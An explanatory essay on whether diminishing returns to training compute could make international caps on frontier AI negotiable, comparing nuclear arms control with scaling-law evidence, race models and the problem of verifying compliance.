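# Could diminishing returns to compute make limits on frontier AI negotiable?

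## The question and its terms

Arms control agreements limit weapons that rival states would otherwise keep building. One of the two agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union reached in May 1972, at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), froze the number of long-range missile launchers on each side. In the decade before, Pentagon planners had calculated how much damage a nuclear attack would do as the number of warheads grew, and had found that additional warheads eventually added less and less. In *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces* (December 1964), US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told President Lyndon Johnson that the United States would meet "rapidly diminishing returns" beyond about 400 warheads delivered on Soviet cities, because each further warhead would fall on a smaller city.

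So planners found a point of "enough", and ceilings followed some years later. It is hard to establish whether the first helped bring about the second, but the sequence suggests an argument about artificial intelligence. Developers make AI systems more capable partly by using more computation. If additional computation also reaches a point where it adds little capability, the United States and China (or any two rivals) might each conclude that more is not worth having, and they would give up little by accepting a ceiling. If it doesn't, a state that accepts a ceiling gives up something it wants and has to trust that its rival is giving it up too.

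### Compute, training and inference

Compute is the amount of calculation used to make or run an AI model. The word can also mean the chips and data centers that do the calculating, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report*, but here it means the calculation. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. FLOP/s measures speed, as the number of these operations done per second.

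Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 data-center chips can perform 10²² FLOP in about a week, according to a calculation in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary. Bengio and colleagues write that the largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP by early 2026. That is ten thousand times as much, and would take the same sixteen chips about 190 years.

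Training produces a model, which is a network of adjustable numbers called weights. An algorithm gradually changes the weights in response to the network's mistakes on examples. The first stage, pre-training, uses billions or trillions of pieces of text, image or sound and runs on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Post-training then refines the model, for instance with hand-picked examples or rewards for correct answers. Training compute includes all the computation done before the model goes into use.

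Inference is the use of a trained model to answer a question or do a task. Each answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute that training took, but models produce a great many answers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimated that most AI compute already went to inference rather than training. Developers can also use more compute on a single answer by having the model write out long intermediate reasoning or try the same problem many times. This inference-time compute is a second way to increase capability, and a limit on training does not restrict it.

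A frontier model is one that is among the most advanced at a given time, so which models count as frontier changes. A rule for "frontier models" and a rule for models above a fixed number of FLOP may cover the same systems when an agreement is signed but quite different ones three years later.

### What a cap could limit

An agreement could limit training runs, so that nobody may use more than, say, 10²⁵ FLOP to produce a model. It could limit hardware by capping the combined speed of the chips anyone may hold. Or it could limit capability by forbidding models that can do certain things, whatever went into making them.

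*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats a total in FLOP and a speed in FLOP/s as alternative ways to write a compute threshold. However, the first limits training runs, while the second limits hardware. A limit on runs alone lets a country own any number of chips and use them for inference, or for a thousand permitted runs at once. A limit on hardware alone lets it use all its chips on one model for as long as it likes, and a cluster that performs 10²⁵ FLOP in a month performs twelve times that in a year.

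People worry about AI's capabilities, so limiting those would be the natural choice if it were workable. The commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* states a preference for capability limits but uses compute as a proxy, because nobody can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before training it.

Compute has advantages as a proxy. Sastry and colleagues point out that chips are physical objects, made through a supply chain in which a few firms control the key steps. Governments can count chips and withhold them, and large clusters are easy to notice because they draw a lot of power. Data, algorithms and finished models, by contrast, are files that anyone who has them can copy. The drawback of using a proxy is that its link to the real object of concern may weaken over time.

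### Three meanings of "diminishing returns"

People who say that AI faces diminishing returns can mean different things, and the case for a ceiling depends on which they mean.

The mildest claim is that each further unit of compute adds less capability than the one before, but the gains never end. Suppose that 10²⁵ FLOP of training yields a model that can finish one-hour tasks, 10²⁶ FLOP two-hour tasks and 10²⁷ FLOP three-hour tasks. Each extra hour takes ten times as much compute as the last, and more compute can always add another hour. This is an ordinary case of diminishing returns, and it gives no particular place to stop. If the compute that a developer can afford grows tenfold at regular intervals, capability on this curve rises in a straight line over time despite diminishing returns.

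The claim that there is a true ceiling is much stronger. For example, one tenfold increase in compute might raise a test score from 90 percent to 99, and the next might raise it to 99.9, but no amount of spending could raise it above 100. A plateau is the stretch just below the ceiling, where more input brings almost no improvement.

Some apparent ceilings on AI performance come from the metric used to measure it. Percent correct is a bounded metric because it cannot exceed 100. Two models that both score 99 percent may differ a good deal on harder work, a point Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) make in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* about AI benchmarks (standard tests) that are close to saturation. An unbounded metric has no such maximum. One example is a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.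 The nuclear planners used bounded metrics. An attack cannot destroy more than 100 percent of a country's industry, so their curves had to flatten somewhere.

Falling returns and a ceiling can also sit in the same formula. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to compute, data or model size. Gundlach and colleagues use this one:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is training compute and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. However large C becomes, a loss of 1.7 remains. The rest is the reducible loss, which falls by about 30 percent with each tenfold increase in compute, from 0.20 at 10²⁴ FLOP to 0.14 at 10²⁵ and 0.10 at 10²⁶. Each tenfold increase therefore lowers the loss by less than the one before, and the total possible reduction is finite. This is true of prediction error on a fixed body of text, but it doesn't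 follow that capability has a ceiling too, because a small drop in error might make no practical difference or might let a model finish a long piece of work that it would otherwise lose track of halfway through.

In the remaining meaning, further gains in capability are worth little to the technology's owner, even though capability may keep rising. A government might value a model that handles month-long projects at $10 billion and one that handles year-long projects at $10.1 billion. If the better model costs an extra $5 billion to train, the improvement isn't worth the money to that government.

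In arms control this judgment is called sufficiency, and it always means sufficiency for some purpose. The Pentagon's purpose was assured destruction, which McNamara's *Mutual Deterrence* (1967) described as a reliable ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker even after absorbing a surprise first strike. No calculation could settle how much damage was unacceptable. Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who had worked in the office that did the calculations, called the chosen level a judgment in a passage reproduced in the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

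A party that believes it has enough compute can readily accept a ceiling. Diminishing returns, or even a plateau, matter to a negotiator only to the extent that they persuade a party it has enough. They may not do so, because even a very small gain is worth pursuing if whoever is slightly ahead wins.

### The argument in five premises

Falling returns are not the only road to an agreement. Rivals might accept a ceiling because they fear what unrestrained development would do to them both. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models an AI pause of that kind, in which two countries gain from restraint through a lower risk of catastrophe and lower development costs, and nothing in the model requires capability to flatten. The claim at issue is narrower. It holds that the shape of the curve would itself make rivals willing to stop, and it needs all of the following:

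1. Returns to compute fall.
2. They fall far enough that rivals stop valuing more.
3. A fixed cap keeps its meaning over time.
4. Effort cannot simply move to something the cap leaves out.
5. Each side can check that the other complies.

Whether returns to compute diminish depends heavily on how returns are measured. Loss, test scores, the length of tasks a model can complete and the money it earns could each give a different curve for the same series of models. The answer also depends on whether the compute is used for training or inference. Evidence of flattening in one measure or use of compute does not establish it in the others.

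The nuclear comparison is weakest in suggesting that rivals would stop valuing further gains. A second warhead on a city already in ruins adds almost nothing, whatever the other side has, though extra warheads can still be useful for counterforce, the targeting of the other side's weapons. But the value of an AI model may lie largely in being better than the rival's. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) covers two versions of this worry. One is that leads compound, so that a small head start grows into a large one. The other is that a state alone in possession of very powerful AI might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning an ability to get its way in every domain and to keep that position indefinitely. The technical conditions for such an advantage are demanding, and it may never be attainable, but a government that fears it will still be slow to decide that it has enough AI capability.

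AI's economic value also makes limits harder to accept. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with earlier objects of arms control and notes that nuclear weapons have mainly military value, while AI has both military and economic value. Generals can decide that they have enough of a weapon, but countries do not usually reach that point with productivity.

The meaning of a compute cap changes over time because better algorithms and data get more out of the same number of FLOP. Researchers account for this with effective compute, which is raw compute multiplied by those gains. If the gains double every year, a training run at a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP three years after signing is equivalent to a run of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the methods used at signing. For this reason, Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects AI to keep improving under a limit on training compute,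 even one below what developers commonly use.

Growth in hardware causes a separate problem. In Gan's model, the two countries stop advancing their frontier models but keep accumulating chips. As their chip stocks grew, a country that secretly broke the pause would need less time to reach the frozen frontier, and its rival would have less time to respond, even though the nominal capability gap would stay the same.

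All of that can happen without anyone trying to evade the rules. Deliberate substitution is a further problem, and the 1972 agreement is the obvious precedent. It froze launchers but did not cover bombers or the number of warheads, as the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* recounts. Both sides could therefore still fit their missiles with MIRVs, multiple warheads that can each be aimed at a different target. An AI developer under a training cap could likewise spend its money on inference-time compute, or on better data and algorithms. Diminishing returns make this worse, because the less a developer gains from additional training compute, the more it would want to shift its spending anyway. Rivals might then find a training cap easy to sign because it no longer constrained anything they cared about.

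*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) separates the technical question of whether anyone could verify an agreement from the political question of whether states would accept the monitoring this required. On the technical side, Koopmanschap and Barten say inspectors must keep monitored sites from breaking the rules, make sure newly made chips reach such sites, and find hidden chips. Inspectors must still be able to do all three if the compute needed for a violation shrinks and they have to look for a rack of chips instead of a large data center.

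The shape of the curve also affects how thorough inspections must be. If ten times the permitted compute gives only a slight edge, a violator gains little by exceeding the cap, and inspectors can miss some violations without much harm. But on the same curve, a hidden cluster a tenth the size of the declared ones comes close to the frontier. Such a cluster could defeat a treaty meant to keep everyone below some dangerous level of capability, though it would matter little if the aim were to keep two rivals level.

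## Mathematical models: when flattening returns end a race

Gundlach and colleagues consider one developer that spends the same sum on training every year and another that multiplies its spending year after year. They argue that the bigger spender's lead will grow for a few years and then shrink toward nothing because of diminishing returns. If so, a government could put a ceiling on training without falling far behind in the long run, even if its rival accepted no ceiling at all.

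### A fixed budget against a growing one

The argument rests on the loss formula given earlier, L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7, which other researchers had fitted to the results of training runs. C is effective compute, which grows for both developers. Each year, cheaper hardware lets a dollar buy 1.4 times as many FLOP, and better algorithms make each FLOP 2.8 times as effective. A developer's effective compute therefore grows by a factor of 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92 a year, even on a fixed budget.

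The other developer also multiplies its spending by 3.57 a year. Gundlach and colleagues get that number from the compute used in deep-learning training runs, which grew about fivefold a year between 2010 and 2022. Hardware accounts for a factor of 1.4 in that growth, and spending accounts for the remaining factor of 3.57. Altogether, this developer's effective compute grows 14-fold a year.

Both start with $1,000, which buys about 10²⁰ FLOP and leaves a reducible loss of 0.85. After t years the difference between their losses is

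gap = 0.85 × (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

or, to put it more simply, 0.85 × (0.81^t − 0.66^t). Each year the fixed-budget developer keeps 81 percent of its reducible loss and the growing developer keeps 66 percent. The gap opens at first because the growing developer removes loss faster. Soon, though, it has little left to remove, while the other still has plenty.

The gap peaks at the moment when both remove loss at the same rate. A developer's rate is 0.155 times its remaining reducible loss times the natural logarithm of its yearly growth factor, so at the peak

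3.92^(−0.155t) × ln 3.92 = 14^(−0.155t) × ln 14

Since 14 / 3.92 = 3.57, this rearranges to 3.57^(0.155t) = ln 14 / ln 3.92 = 1.93. Taking logarithms gives

t = ln 1.93 / (0.155 × ln 3.57) = 0.658 / 0.197 ≈ 3.3 years

| Year | Spending of the growing developer, as a multiple of the fixed budget | Reducible loss, fixed budget | Reducible loss, growing budget | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
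| 1 | 3.6 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | about 70 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 10 | about 340,000 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 20 | about 110 billion | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |

In year 20, the growing developer would spend about $110 trillion on training, roughly the output of the world economy, for an advantage of 0.01.

The starting budget affects how large the gap gets but not when it peaks, because it does not appear in the formula for the peak's timing. For any budget, the years to the peak are counted from the year when that budget was state of the art, which Gundlach and colleagues put at 2017 for $1,000. The exponent does affect the timing. With an older scaling law, whose exponent is 0.057 instead of 0.155, the peak comes after about nine years (Gundlach and colleagues write about ten).

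The model also assumes that everyone shares in algorithmic progress, which is doubtful. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models and found that, among smaller models, some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others. If the fixed-budget developer benefited from cheaper hardware but not from algorithmic progress, the gap would peak after 5.8 years, at 0.55 instead of 0.20. Rival states have good reason to keep their methods secret, so they may be closer to this case.

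A treaty cap would count FLOP, not dollars, so cheaper hardware would not help a state that observed it. If a state stays at 10²⁶ FLOP while its rival's runs grow fivefold a year, and both benefit from the same algorithms, the same formula shows the rival's lead peaking at 0.033 after 3.8 years, even though the rival is then using more than 400 times as much compute. The lead is so small because a developer at 10²⁶ FLOP has already removed most of the loss it can remove.

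It is hard to tell whether a difference of 0.033 is small in practice. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much text an ideal observer who sees both models' predictions would need to tell, with 95 percent confidence, which model is better. For a gap of 0.033, the observer needs about 80 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly a paragraph. They also translate loss into scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic subjects, and find that the growing developer's advantage again rises and then falls. The advantage lasts longer when a task requires several correct answers in a row.

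### Checks against real models

Gundlach and colleagues looked for this pattern in two places in public data and found it in only one. They compared the best model available at 50 cents to a dollar per million tokens with the best model at any price, and the gap on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam, narrowed considerably. Their theory predicts fast convergence here because a user whose inference costs fall tenfold can run a model ten times as large, which corresponds to about 100 times the training compute. Eventually the user can run the best model there is. But someone has to train that model first, and a state under a training cap could not count on its rival selling it access to models from larger training runs.

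For a training cap, the relevant comparison is between models with different training budgets, and the researchers call the data on this inconclusive. They used the number of weights in a model as a rough stand-in for training compute, which developers seldom publish. By that measure, the gap between small models and the best ones looked constant or growing. For models with seven billion weights, the theory predicts that the gap will peak around 2027, so a gap that was still growing in 2025 would not refute it. However, the largest gap they observed was in 2023 and 2024, which does not fit the predicted path.

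Newer data show that the leading model's advantage has shrunk. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) used ratings from LM Arena, where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the top model's rating lead over the models ranked 10th, 20th and 50th fell by 53, 61 and 66 percent, respectively. The number of developers within 100 rating points of the leader rose 2.4-fold.

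These developers were not on fixed budgets, so the gaps may have narrowed as much because they invested more as because returns fell at the top. Raman and colleagues don't claim to have identified the cause. In their theoretical model, falling returns close the gaps only if developers who are behind also keep improving in proportion to how far behind they are. If cumulative investments diverge, those developers may never catch up.

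### Bounded and unbounded metrics

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the original paper's result depended on using a metric with a limit, such as loss, which has a floor, or an exam score, which has a maximum. The three researchers behind the original paper wrote it with two colleagues a year later. The paper considers any metric that never falls as compute rises, and two developers whose effective compute grows exponentially at different rates. It calls the metric "meek" if the gap between the developers on that metric eventually vanishes and "mighty" if it doesn't.

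Every bounded metric is meek, meaning that the difference between two developers' scores disappears as compute grows. A score that never falls and cannot pass a maximum has to approach some highest value, and both developers approach the same one, though one gets close sooner. The proof uses no facts about AI, so if an analyst measures two countries' models in percent correct, their eventual convergence follows from the choice of metric.

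For an unbounded metric, the gap closes only if the metric grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute (given a mild condition on how smoothly the metric grows). This condition is very demanding because log log C itself grows so slowly. Going from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰ FLOP raises it only as much as going from 10¹⁰ to 10²⁰.

The growth factors above show why the boundary lies there. After many years, the logarithm of each developer's compute is roughly the number of years times the logarithm of its growth factor. For growth factors of 14 and 3.92, the ratio between the two developers' logarithms of compute approaches 1.93. Taking the logarithm again turns this constant ratio into a constant difference, ln 1.93 = 0.66. On a metric equal to log log C, the growing developer would therefore stay ahead by about 0.66 forever.

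A metric that rises with the logarithm of compute has diminishing returns in the mild sense that each added unit of compute raises it by less, but it is still on the diverging side of the boundary, so the gap on it widens every year.

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with two software engineers who use AI to write code. One has to check the code every few hours and wants the work in each interval to be right as often as possible. The other wants to hand over the longest task the model can finish with a tolerable error rate. Success within an interval cannot exceed 100 percent, so the engineer who checks the code will have less and less reason to pay for a larger model, while the one who delegates long tasks will always have a reason to do so.

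Their appendix contains the constants needed to put numbers on this. They assume that the time horizon of the best models doubles every seven months and that a fixed-budget model moves along the same path at about 55 percent of the speed. One-hour tasks can stand in for the engineer who checks:

| Years after a common start | Success on one-hour tasks, frontier and fixed budget | Time horizon, frontier and fixed budget |
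|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99.4% and 87% | 400 hours and 9.5 hours |
| 12 | 99.997% and 99.1% | 154,000 hours and 250 hours |

Between years 7 and 12, the gap in success shrinks from 12 percentage points to less than one, while the gap in task length grows from about 400 hours to about 75 years of full-time work. Both columns compare the same models. Fogelson and colleagues describe their estimates as stylized, not forecasts, and the exact figures matter much less than the fact that the two gaps move in opposite directions.

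*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses simple arithmetic to link the two measures. It assumes that a task has many steps, that the model has the same chance of getting each one right, and that any mistake ruins the whole task. A model that is right 99 percent of the time then has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. At 99.9 percent the figure is 693 steps, and at 99.99 percent it is 6,931. Each gain in accuracy is smaller than the last, but still multiplies the length of the task by about ten. Real models can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so the relation will be looser in practice.

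Other bounded metrics also have unbounded counterparts. Chess engines on cheap phones now beat world champions, so running one on a supercomputer would add nothing if the metric is winning against humans. But measured by their strength against each other, chess engines can keep improving. Mertens and colleagues find that each tenfold increase in training compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro, and log-odds have no maximum. An increase of 0.79 raises the chance of a correct answer from 50 percent to 69, from 90 percent to 95, or from 99 percent to 99.5.

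The unbounded scales could be just as artificial as the bounded ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the scores of 179 models on 38 bounded benchmarks into a single capability scale with no maximum. It assumes that every benchmark score follows an S-curve as capability rises, so the lack of a maximum is partly built in. But the scale also tracks models' time horizon, the length of tasks they can complete, which the paper did not use to construct it. A rise of one unit corresponds to a roughly 40-fold increase in time horizon. This suggests that the scale captures something real that individual benchmarks stop measuring as scores approach their maximum.

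### Two states on the same curve

Whether flattening returns end a race depends heavily on what states want, as an invented example shows. Two states, A and B, have each trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of $1 billion. Capability rises with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds one unit of capability. A run with ten times the compute costs an extra $9 billion.

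Suppose first that only the lead matters, and that each state values a lead of one unit at $50 billion and dreads a deficit of one unit equally. The payoffs, in billions of dollars for A and then B, are:

| | B stays | B scales up |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays** | 0, 0 | −50, +41 |
| **A scales up** | +41, −50 | −9, −9 |

Each state does better by scaling up, whatever the other does. Both scale up and end up level again, but $9 billion poorer. The flatness of the curve doesn't help end the race, because the next tenfold increase offers the same one-unit lead as the last.

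From 10²⁷ FLOP, the cost of the next step rises to $90 billion at the same prices. That is more than the $50 billion the lead is worth, so the race pauses. If hardware gets cheaper by a factor of 1.4 a year, the step will cost less than $50 billion in under two years and the race will resume. Falling returns therefore slow this race to the pace at which compute gets cheaper, without ending it.

Suppose instead that each state only wants a model with a fixed level of capability, which 10²⁶ FLOP provides. Scaling up further would cost $9 billion and gain a state nothing, whatever its rival does. The race therefore ends without a treaty, and neither side would lose anything from a cap at 10²⁶ FLOP. If that level required 10²⁷ FLOP and were worth $50 billion to each state, both would pay to reach it, and neither would want a cap below it.

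States that care only about the lead may still accept a ceiling. In the table, both states prefer staying put to scaling up together, so each would gain $9 billion from an agreement that held. But breaking it in secret is worth $41 billion. A state that wants only a fixed level has no such incentive to cheat, so its rival hardly needs to inspect it. The shape of the payoff may therefore affect how closely states have to monitor each other more than whether they sign.

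Most states would presumably care about both their own capability and their rival's. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) represents this as a state's own capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a "rivalry coefficient", ψ. At ψ = 1, only the lead matters. At ψ = 0.5, each state is half a unit better off if both gain one unit, so a mutual cap means giving up that benefit. A state that advances one unit alone is a full unit better off in either case. Greater rivalry therefore reduces what states give up under a mutual cap, but it doesn't make cheating less attractive.

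The example assumes that capability has no ceiling. If it has one, the lead that money can buy shrinks as both states approach it, and so does a payoff proportional to that lead. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reaches this result for companies, where a performance ceiling lets smaller developers catch up with the leaders. But the paper makes an exception for zero-sum competition, in which value comes only from beating an opponent. In algorithmic trading, for instance, being slightly faster can capture most of the profit.

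Fogelson and colleagues concede that their theorems do not cover rewards of this kind, because they depend on rank, not the size of the gap. Two models may be converging on the same score, but at any given date the one with more compute is still slightly ahead, and that may be all that matters between rival states.

Convergence can even make an agreement harder to keep. In Gan's model of a pause, a follower six months behind initially gets 81 percent of its progress from ideas that diffuse from the leader. If the leader stops, fewer of these ideas remain to pick up, and a follower that secretly continues needs 12 months to catch up. A follower that has as much compute as the leader and relies on its own research needs only 4.4 months. Deterring this follower from advancing secretly takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the monitoring cost in Gan's main example, it and the leader cannot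 sustain an agreement.

### Which metric do states care about?

The payoffs in these models are assumptions. Gan gives survival a value of 1 and strategic control a value of 4, and acknowledges that neither number is based on evidence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that choose between racing and pausing. It makes the capability gap between them a central variable, on the grounds that relative advantage determines who succeeds. This is reasonable, but a model that assumes it cannot be used to test whether governments value the lead or would settle for a fixed level of capability.

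The purpose of a cap also matters. Fogelson and colleagues apply their results to export controls on chips, which are meant to hold down a rival's capabilities. They argue that if a bounded metric is the right one, these controls only delay the rival, because better hardware and algorithms eventually bring it to the same level. If an unbounded metric is right, the controls can preserve a gap for as long as they last. A treaty meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of dangerous capability faces the same difficulty, and for this reason Gundlach and colleagues warn that restricting total compute may not be enough.

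Even within a single field, the right metric can vary. Fogelson and colleagues cite reproducing a known software vulnerability as an example of a threshold: once a model can do it reliably, doing it better adds little. The number of targets an attacker can hit at once has no such limit, and the ability to outwit adapting defenders depends on how good those defenders are. A government that wanted only to reproduce known vulnerabilities might decide that it had enough compute, while one planning for a contest with a rival's cyber forces could want more, even with the same models and scaling curve.

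## Training experiments: what more compute and data buy

The loss formula in the mathematical models comes from experiments. Researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, test how well each one predicts text it wasn't trained on, and fit a curve to the results. They can then extend the curve to models nobody has trained yet. Most claims about whether AI is about to plateau depend on this extrapolation.

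### Two experiments that disagreed

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models ranging in size from 768 weights to 1.5 billion weights. They collected about 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and held back 660 million for testing. The loss followed a power law, meaning that multiplying an input by a fixed factor always multiplied the loss by a fixed factor. Doubling the number of weights cut the loss by 5 percent. For compute, the exponent was about 0.05, so a tenfold increase cut the loss by 11 percent.

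Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so the total compute C is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. A developer with a fixed compute budget therefore has to choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most extra compute into model size. With ten times the compute, they would have trained a model about five times as large on about twice as much text.

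Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded instead that ten times the compute called for roughly three times the weights and three times the text. They trained over 400 models, with up to 16 billion weights. In one of their three methods, they fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and trained models of several sizes at each. At every budget, a middle size did best, because smaller models lacked capacity and larger ones saw too little text.

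To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model from their company, DeepMind. Gopher had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, over seven points more than Gopher. According to the fitted formula, the better split between weights and data lowered the loss about as much as tripling the compute would have, but the two models would have counted the same under a cap on FLOP.

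Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that Kaplan's team had mishandled the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights and normally falls during training. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this with more than 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They started with a set-up like Kaplan's, where the best model size grew as compute to the power of 0.84. Counting the compute used by the model's last layer lowered the exponent to 0.71. Shortening the warm-up phase, which had taken up much of the training of small models, lowered it to 0.60. Correcting how the learning rate fell, which Hoffmann's team had suspected was the problem, lowered it only to 0.57. Tuning the training settings separately for each model size then gave 0.50, in line with Hoffmann's result.

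Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute much of the disagreement to Kaplan's team not counting the weights that convert tokens into numbers. These weights are a negligible share of a large model, but most of Kaplan's models were small enough for them to be a big share.

Kaplan and colleagues used their curves to guess where progress might end. Under their recommended split, the amount of text grew slowly with compute, while their own results implied that a model could not get below a certain loss on a given amount of text. Their predicted loss reached that limit at around 10²⁴ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and they conjectured that language models might reach their best possible performance there. The largest runs have since used more than 100 times that much compute, and Bengio and colleagues report that more compute in initial training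 still improves models. The predicted plateau came largely from the advice to add so little text, which itself resulted from flaws in the experiment.

### What a tenfold increase buys

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula to their results:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 × N^(−0.34) + 410.7 × D^(−0.28)

The first term is the floor. The second shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. If a developer splits compute optimally between model size and training text, both terms shrink at the same rate, and the exponent on compute is the product of the two exponents divided by their sum. With the two exponents given to one more decimal place, that is (0.339 × 0.285) / (0.339 + 0.285) = 0.155, the exponent that Gundlach and colleagues use.

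With this exponent, a tenfold increase in compute leaves 10^(−0.155), or 70 percent, of the reducible loss. Halving that loss takes 2^(1/0.155) ≈ 88 times the compute (Fogelson and colleagues say roughly 90). If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, compute alone will still halve the reducible loss about every 2.8 years.

Later researchers have revised the exponent slightly. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of Hoffmann's results from the positions and colors of dots in a published graph. It found that the original fitting software had stopped before reaching the best fit, and that the reported error margins were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) fitted the same reconstructed data with a small neural network instead of a formula.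 *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) argues from theory that the exponent must be one-sixth for models of the current type, whatever text they learn from.

| Fit | Exponent on compute | Reducible loss left after a tenfold increase | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 0.155 | 70% | 88 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 0.178 | 66% | 49 times |
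| Barkeshli and colleagues, 2026 | 0.16 | 69% | 76 times |
| Liu and Gore, 2026 | 0.167 | 68% | 64 times |

The first three rows all use Hoffmann's training runs, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Liu and Gore also checked their exponent against a separate family of models, Farseer, and it fitted well. If they are right, better methods and data will lower the whole curve without making it steeper, and halving the reducible loss will still take about 64 times the compute.

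The floor is much less certain than the exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate it at 1.82, compared with 1.69 in the original formula. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the predicted loss is 0.14 above the floor in the original formula and 0.09 above it in the corrected one. The two estimates of the floor differ by 0.13, about as much as the remaining possible improvement under either formula. Claims that models are close to the floor therefore depend on a number that these experiments don't determine precisely.

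Some forecasts omit the floor. Lu (2025), in *The Race to Efficiency*, uses an exponent of 0.048 and no floor, and calculates that reducing the loss from 1.0 to 0.68 would take about 3,000 times as much compute if efficiency never improved. With Hoffmann's text and formula, no amount of compute would reduce the loss to 0.68, because that is below the floor. Barkeshli and colleagues show that omitting the floor can make the estimated exponent less than half its proper value. Kaplan and colleagues also omitted the floor, which accounts for part of the difference between their exponent and Hoffmann's.

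### How far the curves can be trusted

Extrapolation has worked well in some cases. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) recounts that OpenAI predicted the final loss of GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. On a far smaller scale, *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) extended a curve to ten times the largest compute budget used to fit it, predicting a loss of 2.74 against a measured 2.76.

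The experiments also give some evidence against an early plateau. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the losses of their small models with both power laws and exponential curves, which level off much sooner. When the amount of text varied, the squared error was 50 to 100 times smaller for the power laws. When model size varied, it was 5 to 100 times smaller in all cases but one. Within the range researchers have tested, the loss keeps falling slowly, as a power law would predict.

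But that range ends well short of today's biggest training runs, which use over 30,000 times Hoffmann's largest fixed budget of 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that their own compute-loss frontier was slightly curved, so extrapolating from small models gave different predictions than extrapolating from large ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that their advice on splitting compute between model size and training data holds up when the analysis changes, while *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in the fixed-budget method. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model whose slope can differ from one regime to another.

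A planner could reasonably use these curves to predict the loss of the next model or two, if developers train those models in much the same way. The curves can't rule out a change of slope at 10²⁸ FLOP. They also cover only pre-training, so even a firmly established floor on loss wouldn't show how much developers could gain from later stages of training.

### Limits on data

The formula assumes that developers can always find more text. By Hoffmann's fixed-budget estimates, the best model for 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP has a trillion weights and needs 26.5 trillion tokens of text, while the best model for 1.75 × 10²⁸ FLOP has ten trillion weights and needs 292 trillion tokens.

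Hoffmann's collection of web pages, books, news and code held about 2.4 trillion tokens, judging by how much of it was used to train Chinchilla. Even the smaller requirement is eleven times that. Good sources also run out sooner than text in general. Chinchilla's training went through the Wikipedia text 3.4 times but used only a fifth of the news.

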